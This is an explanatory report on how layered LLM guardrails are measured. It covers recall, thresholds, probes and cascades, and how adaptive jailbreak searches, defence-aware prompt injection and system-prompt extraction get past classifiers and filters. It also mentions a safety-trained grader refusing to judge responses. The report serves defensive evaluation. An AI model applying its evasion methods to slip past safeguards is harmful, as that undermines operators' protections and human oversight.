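# How well layered LLM guardrails catch attacks designed to evade them

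## What a guardrail stack is and what its recall measures

A guardrail, or safeguard, is a component around or inside a large language model that can block, flag or alter a request or a response. Companies that build products on these models use guardrails to keep the models from helping with things like weapons development or computer intrusion, and to keep outsiders from taking control of the models. No known guardrail catches everything, so developers usually apply several to the same traffic. Together they form a guardrail stack, and each guardrail is a layer. Recall is the share of attack prompts that a layer, or the whole stack, catches.

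### The path of one request

A user's message to a chatbot usually goes through a set of fixed rules, such as lists of forbidden phrases, before it reaches the model. Rules take almost no compute to run, and anyone can check why one was triggered. But they work less well on attacks that depart from known patterns, according to *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025). A likelihood filter (also called a perplexity filter) often sits at the same point. It uses a language model to measure how improbable the text is and blocks anything too improbable. This works against automated attacks that leave a string of gibberish in the prompt.

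The next layer is the input classifier, a separate model trained to sort prompts into harmful and harmless. Meta's Prompt Guard is a small one, with 86 million parameters. Other developers use guard models with billions of parameters, or have a general-purpose language model classify prompts according to a written policy. An input classifier responds to meaning as well as wording, and it can block a request before the main model processes it. Its weakness is that it has only the request to work from, because the main model hasn't answered yet.

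The main model then processes the message. Its developer has trained it to decline certain requests, which is itself a line of defence, though its strength varies widely between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety measures), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

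A probe can read the model's activations during that processing. These are the numbers that the network computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. A probe can also stop a reply halfway through. However, a company that rents a model over the internet normally cannot access its activations, so only whoever runs the model can install a probe.

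The output classifier comes last and checks the model's reply. Harmful content should be easier to detect once it has been written, but a reply can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. Anthropic's researchers therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time, while the model is still writing. When Wang and colleagues ran the same detector before and after the model, it always added more delay after the model.

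OpenAI also lists a layer called offline detection, which examines past traffic and so comes too late to change the reply. Some guardrails never block anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a seven-layer stack in which one layer was a fixed instruction that primes the model to refuse. Another layer sent the model several copies of each prompt with some characters swapped and took a vote over the replies. Neither layer returns a block decision, so neither has a recall in the strict sense. One can score such layers only by counting the harmful replies that still come out.

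### Veto stacks and gated cascades

The same layers can be combined into different systems. In a veto stack, any one layer can block a prompt, so an attack gets through only if every layer lets it pass. Suppose two layers screen 100 attack prompts. The first catches 80 and the second catches 60, but 55 of those 60 are also caught by the first, so the pair catches 85. Wrongly blocked requests add up in the same way. If each layer wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 legitimate requests, and 4 of those are flagged by both, the stack blocks 16. As long as layers only block and never alter the text, adding one can increase the number of attacks caught and the number of legitimate requests blocked, but it can't reduce either.

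A gated cascade uses a first layer that needs little compute to decide which traffic a more compute-intensive second layer examines. If the first layer flags 90 of 100 attacks and 50 of 1,000 legitimate requests, the second layer examines those 140 items and might block 85 attacks and 2 legitimate requests. Because a flag from the first layer only sends a request onward, the developer can let that layer flag freely. But the 10 attacks it missed never reach the second layer, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed the first layer's. A veto stack, by contrast, catches at least as many attacks as its best layer would alone, provided the set of prompts is fixed.

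Cunningham and colleagues describe a working cascade. A linear probe monitors every exchange with the model and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that Anthropic built from one of its smaller language models. The final score is a weighted blend of the two, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, so the probe's score still affects the verdict after escalation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, about one in 110 of those the probe had escalated. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a full exchange classifier on all traffic.

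Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that reordering the seven components of their veto stack would make it a different system, because a layer that rewrites the prompt changes what the later layers receive.

### Counting what a stack catches

The basic measures can all be calculated from one table. The table continues the veto stack example above with invented figures, and now also counts the model's own refusals.

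| | A guardrail blocks | Guardrails pass, model declines | Guardrails pass, model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 85 | 11 | 4 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 16 | 14 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is 85 out of 100, or 85%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 15%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the guardrails flag or block, which is 16 in 1,000, or 1.6%. The false-refusal rate is higher, at 30 in 1,000, because it counts every legitimate request that gets no answer, whichever component is responsible. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a harmful response after every guardrail and the model's own refusals, is 4%.

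The first column depends on a threshold. Most classifiers and probes produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system treats a prompt as an attack. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues, who work for a guardrail vendor, define a guardrail that passes text if its score is at or below the threshold and otherwise returns nothing. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds so that each scoring layer blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. Cunningham and colleagues generally set theirs for a 0.1% false-positive rate on a public collection of chatbot conversations, which is a much stricter limit.

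Even a 1.6% false positive rate is high in practice. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the stack in the table blocks about 190 legitimate requests for every attack it stops.

### Why one minus attack success is not recall

In the table, 96 of the 100 attacks fail. The stack catches 85 of them, and the other 11 fail because the model declines to answer, so the stack catches 85% of attacks, not 96%.

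The gap can be far wider than that. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails around Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In one of their attacks, a second language model keeps revising the prompt. Without any guardrail, 13% of those attempts succeeded. A perplexity filter in front of the model let every prompt through, and 14% succeeded. Inferring recall from the success rate would give 86%, but the filter's actual recall was zero. Prompt Guard let through 94% of the same kind of attack, but only 17% ended in a harmful answer.

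Alotaibi and Ahmed provide a cleaner example with a different open model, Vicuna-7B. Their likelihood filter blocked none of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and 7% of attempts succeeded, the same as with no filter. It also blocked none of 100 prompts that an automated search had tuned to get past it, and 72% of those attempts succeeded. The filter's recall was zero in both tests, but the success rates differed because the tuned prompts overcame the model's own refusals more often.

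Attack success can therefore change a lot when the model changes, even if the guardrails behave exactly as before. The tuned attack in that study succeeded on about 74 of 100 harmful tasks against the undefended Vicuna and about 15 against Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. Three of the five blocking layers had identical block rates on both models because they run without using the model they protect. A company that wants to know how much harmful output gets through needs the attack success rate. Recall is the better measure if the question is only whether a guardrail is worth including, since a low attack success rate around a well-trained model is weak evidence of the guardrail's value.

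Comparing the miss rates of classifiers that read prompts with those that read replies can be misleading. If the model has already refused, its reply contains nothing harmful to catch, and Wang and colleagues do not count letting that reply through as a miss. For the output detectors they tested (the reply-reading versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner), the miss rate therefore equals the attack success rate. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, missed 28.0% of attacks when it read prompts and 14.1% when it read replies, but the attack success rates were nearly the same, at 13.5% and 14.1% respectively.

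On legitimate traffic, the model's own refusals can also be mistaken for a filter's false positives. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna on its own refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. With the likelihood filter added, the total was still 8, and the filter caused none of those refusals. The system's false-refusal rate was therefore 8%, while the filter's false-positive rate was zero.

### Defence in depth and its assumption

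Guardrail stacks rely on defence in depth, an idea older than language models. It means using several protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them. Nuclear power plants, for instance, combine reliable normal operation with surveillance and emergency plans. The best-known picture of the idea is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes in it and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) applies this picture to language models, arguing that the model at the centre has a security gap that no existing method is guaranteed to close. The picture assumes that layers fail on different inputs. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this assumption affects the risk: ten protections that each fail a tenth of the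 time all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if the failures coincide perfectly. For guardrails, the assumption has mostly gone unchecked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that the security literature recommends stacking but had not measured, for any pair of language-model safeguards, whether the two fail on different inputs.

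The Swiss cheese model also does not show that an attacker can search for the place where the holes line up, whereas in accidents they line up by chance.

### Which attacks, and written against what

The two main kinds of attack on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injection, and recall on one is a poor guide to recall on the other. A jailbreak tries to get the model to produce something that its safety measures forbid. Prompt injection targets an application built on the model by joining hostile text to the developer's trusted instructions, perhaps through a web page or document that the application has fetched. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints a passage in which Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", says that an attack is not prompt injection unless it combines trusted and untrusted text.

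A detector has to find different things in jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak usually contains a harmful request. An injected instruction to forward a file may be ordinary text that is objectionable only because of where it came from, and a classifier that reads only the user's message will never receive it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls language-model systems "inherently confusable" and advises designers to rely more on fixed limits to what the system can do than on keeping malicious content away from the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports robustness to the two kinds of attack separately, which seems the right practice.

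Interpreting any recall figure also requires knowing whether the attacks took the defence into account. A static test uses a fixed set of prompts written without reference to the guardrail under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompts based on how the defence responds. Wang and colleagues include several attacks that an optimiser had tuned against the target model but not against the guardrail. Every guardrail around that model faced the same prompts, so these attacks are also static with respect to the guardrail.

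The likelihood filter in the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed shows how much recall can depend on the attack. The filter caught all 100 harmful requests that had the same ready-made string of characters appended, but at the same threshold it caught none of the prompts that a search had optimised to evade it.

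## How a stress test turns evasion attacks into a recall figure

A stress test runs attacks against a guardrail or a stack of guardrails and counts how many get through. The tester first picks a set of harmful tasks, sets thresholds using legitimate traffic, and decides what the attacker knows and what resources it can use. The tester then runs the attack, grades the responses, repeats the test with new random seeds, and reports an interval around the result. Alotaibi and Ahmed document each of these choices for their seven-layer stack.

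### Harmful tasks, and a model that sometimes fails

Researchers call the harmful tasks "behaviours". Alotaibi and Ahmed took 100 of them from JailbreakBench, a public collection that pairs its harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics. Each behaviour is a plain request that the attack is designed to get answered.

A poor set of behaviours can make a stress test invalid. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak study and found that many asked for nothing forbidden, such as tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. The test would wrongly record a miss if a guardrail let the request for dating tips through.

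The stack also needs a model to protect. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their main test on Vicuna-7B because its own defences are weak, and a model that refuses nearly everything leaves its guardrails little to stop. They repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat. With no guardrail attached, Llama-2 also refused half of the 100 matched harmless requests, which left less room to measure the false refusals that each layer adds. Two quick runs on the undefended model, one with the attacks and one with the harmless requests, can reveal these problems early. The drawback of choosing weak targets is that both models are small and date from 2023, and Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that their results hold for the largest models.

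The seven layers work as follows.

| Layer | What it does | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Scores how improbable the prompt's text is, a short window at a time | Blocks 1% of ordinary instructions |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Scores surface oddities in the text without using a model | Blocks 1% of ordinary instructions |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the protected model's activations about halfway through the network | Blocks 1% of ordinary instructions |
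| Early-layer probe | Reads the activations near the start of the network | Blocks 1% of ordinary instructions |
| Guard model (8 billion parameters) | Classifies the prompt and the reply under a safety policy | None; returns a category |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a fixed instruction that makes refusal more likely | None; never blocks |
| Perturbation aggregator | Sends the model four copies with some characters swapped, then takes a vote | None; never blocks |

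### Thresholds

The 805 ordinary instructions used to set the thresholds appear in neither the attack benchmark nor the probes' training data. Setting the thresholds on separate instructions prevents the tester from looking at the results and then picking the setting that makes a detector look best.

However, the 1% false-positive limit held only for traffic that resembled those instructions. At the same threshold, the middle-layer probe blocked 26 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests and 15% of 400 requests from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. A company whose customers often ask about medicines or computer security would probably have to raise the threshold to stay at 1%, which would lower recall.

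### What the attacker knows and may change

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of attacker access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. At the highest level, the attacker can see the model's parameters and internal computations. At the middle level, the attacker can send any input and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text or verdict. At all three levels, they assume the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention in security research dating back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on ciphers.

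The attacker in the seven-layer study knows the layer under attack. During the search, the likelihood filter, the token-anomaly statistic and the probes check every candidate prompt exactly as they would in deployment. Running the guard model on every candidate would take too much compute, so it checks only the most promising ones at intervals.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two families of attack. Their genetic search can change the sentences around a harmful request but not the request itself. In their rewriting attack, a language model reads the target's replies and can reword the request. For comparison, they also ran two static tests, one with the plain requests and one with a ready-made string attached to the same requests.

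In an adaptive test like this one, recall is the share of behaviours for which the search found no prompt that got past the layer within its budget. The search tries many prompts for each behaviour but submits only one, which is a prompt that the layer lets through if the search has found any. The guard model's recall of 96% against the genetic search on Vicuna therefore means that the search failed to get past it on 96 of 100 behaviours, not that the guard blocked 96% of all the prompts it checked.

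The tester must also define a catch, including whether a request that a layer sends for human review counts as one.

### Why static tests overstate recall

Many prompts in static tests are public and worked against older models, so the detector's developer may have trained on them. Even if the developer never saw them, static tests don't reproduce how a real attacker would stop sending prompts that fail and look for ones that pass.

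Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) argue for defence-aware testing in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They built a guardrail called the Sanitizer for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email and web browsers. The Sanitizer is a language model that rewrites whatever a tool returns, leaving out any instructions an attacker may have planted there. None of the static attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of agent security, succeeded against it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took this partly as evidence that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

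They then ran a harder test on AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks, moving to a stronger attack only when a weaker one had failed. The existing attacks again all failed against the Sanitizer. Prewritten attacks that avoid the usual signs of an injection succeeded in 12.5% of cases. Attacks by a language model that was told about the defence and used feedback to revise them over ten rounds raised the total by 17.5 points to 30%. Against PromptArmor, an earlier defence that detects and deletes suspected injections, the success rate rose from 8% with the existing attacks to 75.5% with all three kinds.

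The two defences were 8 points apart under the static attacks and about 45 points apart under the full test. A developer who relied on the static test would have had little reason to prefer one over the other. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the standard protocol for testing defences against prompt injection should include defence-aware attacks.

Static benchmarks can also make a system look worse than it is. Agent Security Bench, for example, added the attacker's tools to the set the agent had chosen and counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from more than 70% to 9.25%.

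Adaptive tests expose each defence to different prompts, so two results are comparable only if the attackers had similar knowledge, freedom and budgets. Each test also covers only the attacks that one attacker managed to find, so the measured recall is still an upper limit on recall against a more capable attacker.

### Budget and repeated attempts

If an attacker makes 50 attempts against a guardrail with 98% recall, and each has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. After 200 attempts it is about 98%.

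Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Many classifiers give the same prompt the same score every time, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing. Success rates can also vary widely between prompts around an average of 2%. If 2 prompts in 100 always pass and the other 98 never do, an attacker who picks one at random and sends it 50 times still has only a 2% chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each response can do better than the formula predicts.

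The number of attempts can dominate comparisons between published results. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attack success rates are usually measured per goal, not per attack, and that papers differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. In one comparison they re-examined, a method scored 89% by choosing the most promising of 392 responses for each goal, while a rival scored 31% with a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses would succeed 98% of the time.

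Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 requests from the large jailbreak study to Llama-2-7b-chat without any disguise, 50 times each, with the model's output set to be highly random. For 83% of the requests, their automated judge counted at least one response as a success. The best attack in the original study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were harmless, so the 83% doesn't measure danger, but it shows that a success rate based on many attempts needs a baseline in which the attacker just repeats the undisguised request.

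In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measured how results change as a test gets longer. They hid three secrets in the instructions of a Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot and had an automated attacker try to extract them, making ten attacks per round and revising them between rounds. Leaks were scored for severity from 0 to 1, with all three secrets together accounting for 0.9. One defence, the "sandwich", places security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions. Over 25 rounds, it leaked in one of 250 attacks (0.4%), with a severity of 0.05. Over 277 rounds, its leak rate was 3.8% and the worst leak scored 0.95.

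Chance is unlikely to explain the short test's result. If each attack had an independent 3.8% chance of causing a leak, fewer than one in a thousand tests of 250 attacks would produce at most one leak. The attacker was improving. Serious leaks also came suddenly, after long periods with almost none. Deep and colleagues warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds risk greatly overestimating a defence. Even 100 rounds may be too few, since the sandwich defence in their data had no severe leak until round 277. Most of the team work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But their scoring relied on fixed text matching, which anyone with the responses could check.

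The leak rate also shows how counting attacks differs from counting goals. More than 96% of the attacks on the sandwich defence failed, but the attacker still reached its goal.

The number of attempts doesn't fully measure what an attacker can do, though, because the freedom to reword a request can matter more. In the seven-layer study, the genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour on Vicuna, while the rewriting attack tried 24. The rewriting attack did much worse against six of the seven layers. Against the likelihood filter, for example, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 72% for the genetic search. But against the guard model, it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the genetic search.

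Researchers disagree about how large a budget to allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume plentiful computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in a day is not fundamentally secure. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead state their budget and limit their claims to it. An unlimited budget seems right for testing a claim that a guardrail is robust. A company that can suspend an account after repeated blocked requests also needs to know how many attempts a successful attack takes, which a single success rate doesn't show.

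### Grading the responses

A layer's recall does not depend on a grader, because its block decisions need no interpretation. Measuring the attack success rate does require a grader, usually another language model, to decide which responses are harmful.

These automated graders vary widely in accuracy. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task identified 97.4% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose language models rarely flagged harmless responses, but they identified only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. The paper recommends that researchers publish their grader's precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful responses that are flagged), both measured against human labels.

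The expected measured success rate equals the grader's recall times the true success rate, plus the grader's false-positive rate times the share of attacks that failed. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both produce harmful responses half the time, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the grader flags 90% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones. On the second, it flags 76% and 16%. The measured rates are then 60% and 46%, so the second system looks much safer even though the true rates are equal.

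Responses in stress tests are hard to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders become less reliable on responses produced by jailbreak attacks and on those from unfamiliar models.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a grader that had no role in the search. It judged each distinct response five times, with the majority deciding, because pairs of identical calls disagreed on the verdict 4.7% of the time. The grader was a safety-trained model, and it refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. These refusals clustered where attacks had worked, and a second grader from a different developer judged 167 of the 240 responses to be harmful. Counting every refusal to grade as a failed attack would have lowered the genetic search's measured success by 7 to 9 points for most layers.

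One of the two researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample was deliberately difficult: 341 responses on which the five judgments had split, 197 that the grader had refused to judge, and 80 chosen at random from the unanimous ones. The researcher labelled 494 of the 618 harmful. The automated grading had flagged 342 of those 494, which gives it a recall of 0.69, and its precision was 0.85.

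These figures come from difficult cases judged by one person, so they are not a reliable guide to all the responses in the study. Using the human labels where they existed raised attack success by at most 6 points for any layer. An error of that size could easily account for a difference of two or three points between weaker layers, but not for the difference between 3% success against the guard model and 74% against the undefended Vicuna.

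### A high block rate with little protection

A layer can block most attack prompts and still prevent almost no harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed showed this on Llama-2 by running every layer on the same 800 prompts. These were the final prompts from eight searches over the 100 behaviours, one search against each of the seven layers and one against the undefended model.

The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, or 64%, but it hardly changed which prompts produced harmful responses. The correlation between outcomes with the probe and outcomes with no defence was 0.965, where 1 would mean identical outcomes. Llama-2 would have declined most of the blocked requests anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have worked, so the correlation with the undefended model's outcomes was lower, at 0.520.

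The layer with much lower recall therefore changed the outcome more often, so recall is a limited guide to whether a guardrail is worth including. The most relevant prompts are those that succeed without the guardrail, and the tester can identify them only by running the same prompts against the undefended model. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend doing this whenever several layers are tested on the same attacks.

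There is poor evidence that the probe would be a useful backup if Llama-2's own refusals failed. On Vicuna, whose refusals fail often, a probe trained in the same way blocked 30 of 800 prompts.

### Repeated runs and intervals

Both the search and the model's replies involve some chance, so Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each search three times with new seeds, giving 300 attempts per layer. When they reran 700 identical prompts on Vicuna, 6.3% of responses changed even though the model was set to always choose its most likely next token. This happens because tiny differences in the arithmetic can change which token ranks first when two are close. Two runs would not have been enough, because on Llama-2, comparing which behaviours different layers failed on gave a clear answer after two runs but not after three.

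With 300 attempts, the 95% interval for attack success against the guard model was 1.6% to 5.6% under the genetic search and 15.0% to 23.8% under the rewriting attack. The intervals are far apart, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the difference.

A count of zero also needs an interval. The assembled seven-layer stack around Llama-2 produced no harmful response in 300 attempts, which Alotaibi and Ahmed report as no successful attack found within the search budget, "not as a measured zero". If the true success rate were p, the chance of no success in 300 independent attempts would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The test can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate much above 1%. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which here gives 1%.

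Even the 1% bound is optimistic, because the 300 attempts were three runs at the same 100 behaviours. If the repeats added no information, the effective sample would be 100 attempts and the bound would be about 3%. The bound also applies only to the attack, budget and model tested, and most attacks on Llama-2 fail even without guardrails. A bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes.

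## Why a single classifier can miss most adversarial prompts

A classifier can score most attacks above most legitimate requests and still miss nearly all attacks when deployed. Published tests point to four causes. The developer may have set a high threshold to limit false alarms, or trained the classifier on data without examples of the attack. The classifier may process text differently from the model it protects. An attacker may also search for prompts that score low.

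### Good ranking, low recall

Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance with the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Because the area covers all thresholds, it doesn't show how many attacks the classifier will catch at the one threshold a company uses.

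Suppose a classifier's scores for legitimate requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful prompts follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve below x. The area under the ROC curve is then Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, which seems good.

A developer who wants to flag only 1% of legitimate requests must set the threshold at 2.33, because 1% of a standard bell curve lies above that point. The average harmful prompt scores 2, so the classifier misses it. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that score above 2.33, is 1 − Φ(2.33 − 2), or 37%.

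If attackers disguise their prompts so that the mean harmful score drops from 2 to 1, the distance between the harmful and benign score distributions halves. The area under the ROC curve falls to 0.76, but recall at the same threshold falls by three-quarters, to 9%.

| False-positive rate | Threshold | Recall, harmful mean 2 | Recall, harmful mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 39% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 26% |
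| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 2% |

The last row uses the limit that Anthropic's researchers generally set for their own classifiers. Strict limits like this make sense when attacks are rare, because a looser threshold would block mostly legitimate users. But a classifier has to be very good to catch 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The two curves would have to lie 3.6 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an area of 0.995. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the area would have to be 0.999.

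The area under the ROC curve can be high even when a classifier misses most attacks at a low false-positive rate, because rates below 1% take up only the leftmost hundredth of the plot. That strip can add at most 0.01 to the area, so a classifier could catch nothing at a 1% false-positive rate and still have an area of 0.99.

### Default thresholds in practice

The same gap between area and recall appears in measurements, even though real scores don't follow neat bell curves. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested decision models, which return a probability in a single step without writing any text. Companies use them as fast filters in front of larger models. The test used 125 legitimate requests and 125 prompt-injection attacks from Tensor Trust, a collection that came from an online game. Fifty of the legitimate requests contained words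 that also appear in attacks, such as "password" or "override". Each model flagged a prompt if it gave a probability of at least 0.5, the default threshold.

| Model | Area under ROC curve | Attacks caught (of 125) | Legitimate requests flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.933 | 12 | 1 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.988 | 87 | 0 |
| Gemma4-8B, one-token answer | 0.996 | 79 | 0 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.996 | 88 | 0 |
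| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.996 | 100 | 0 |
| Clef-27B | 0.998 | 119 | 0 |

The smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, had an area of 0.933 but caught only 9.6% of the attacks. If its scores had followed the bell curves in the example, it would have caught about 39% at its false-positive rate of 0.8%. But that rate is based on a single false alarm, so the true rate could be much lower, which would explain some of the shortfall.

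Three of the models had the same area to three decimal places, yet their recall ranged from 63% to 80%. Nimble-9B had a smaller area than Gemma4-8B but caught more attacks. A company comparing these models by area would learn little about how they perform with their default settings.

Misses of this kind are the easiest to fix. The developer can run the classifier on legitimate traffic and lower the threshold until false alarms reach the agreed limit. Every model in the table except the smallest flagged no legitimate requests, so their thresholds can probably be lowered, though it is unclear by how much. Delaunay calculates that a filter that flags none of 125 requests could still have a false-positive rate of up to 2.9%.

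A single threshold may also suit some attacks and not others. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) is a filter meant to run on a company's own hardware. A small language model converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. With a threshold of 0.25, which the developers chose on validation data, Reflex-Guard caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts in its main test. It also caught all 60 prompts that carried a string of meaningless characters, giving them an average probability of 0.79.

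The filter caught none of 60 prompts that put a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure. Their average score was 0.05. When Ahmed and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.03, the filter caught all 60. Recall on this attack fell sharply as the threshold rose, from 75% at 0.04 to 33% at 0.06 and zero at 0.07.

The Reflex-Guard paper reports that the lower threshold of 0.03 caused no false positives among 2,000 legitimate prompts, the highest of which scored 0.027. But the paper's figures contradict each other. Most of the 60 attacks reportedly scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. The paper also reports that 95.2% of the prompts flagged in the main test were harmful, which implies that about one in twenty flagged prompts was legitimate and scored above 0.25. The result is a fair illustration of how much can depend on the threshold, but it isn't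 good evidence that the threshold can be lowered without causing false positives.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest applying the lower threshold only to prompts that show structural signs of the attack, such as a claim to be doing research. This would limit false alarms, but an attacker who avoids those signs would still face the default threshold, at which the filter caught nothing.

### Attacks that the training data lacks

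Changing the threshold helps only if the classifier gives attacks higher scores than legitimate requests. A classifier learns to do this from examples, so it may fail on attacks that look different from them.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Most of the prompts came from public collections, and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly, compared with 91.0% of the public ones. All ten models did worse on the new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points.

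These figures are accuracies, so they count legitimate prompts passed as well as attacks caught. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, compared with roughly four in ten of the public prompts. (The exact public share is uncertain because the paper's counts by source add up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445.) A guard model that approved everything would therefore score about 40% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 30 points that had nothing to do with training.

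Qwen3Guard's drop is too large for this to explain. Even if all its mistakes on the public set were missed attacks, it would still have caught 83% of the attacks there. On the new set it gave only 49 correct answers, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 attacks, or 36%. Its recall therefore fell by at least about 47 points.

Young suspects that developers trained their guard models on the public prompts, or on data that contained them. This is plausible, and it would make public benchmark results a poor guide to recall on unseen prompts. But the new prompts also differ in style. Many present a harmful request as academic research or ordinary corporate business, which could make them harder to classify even for a model trained on neither set. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need new prompts written in the same style as the public ones.

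The distinction matters less to a buyer, since the guard model misses the attacks either way. Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts. But the size of the drop alone is a poor measure, because a model that misses most attacks in both sets also has a small drop. The Llama Guard models in the test passed 97% to 99% of legitimate prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the model with the smallest drop, was one of two that sometimes produced harmful content instead of a verdict.

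A classifier can also learn the wrong distinction from its training data. If the harmful examples come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, it can do well in training by learning to tell the collections apart. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked for this in the two probes of their seven-layer stack. They measured how well each probe separated harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark, then how well it separated two collections of entirely harmless prompts. A probe that responds only to harm should score about 0.5 on the second test.

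The early-layer probe had an area of 0.643 for detecting harm and 0.866 for separating the two harmless collections, so it was largely a topic detector. It caught only 21 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. The middle-layer probe was much better at detecting harm, with an area of 0.933, but it also separated the two harmless collections fairly well, at 0.792. That may help explain why the threshold that blocked 1% of ordinary instructions blocked a quarter of the benchmark's harmless requests.

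### Text that the guardrail reads differently

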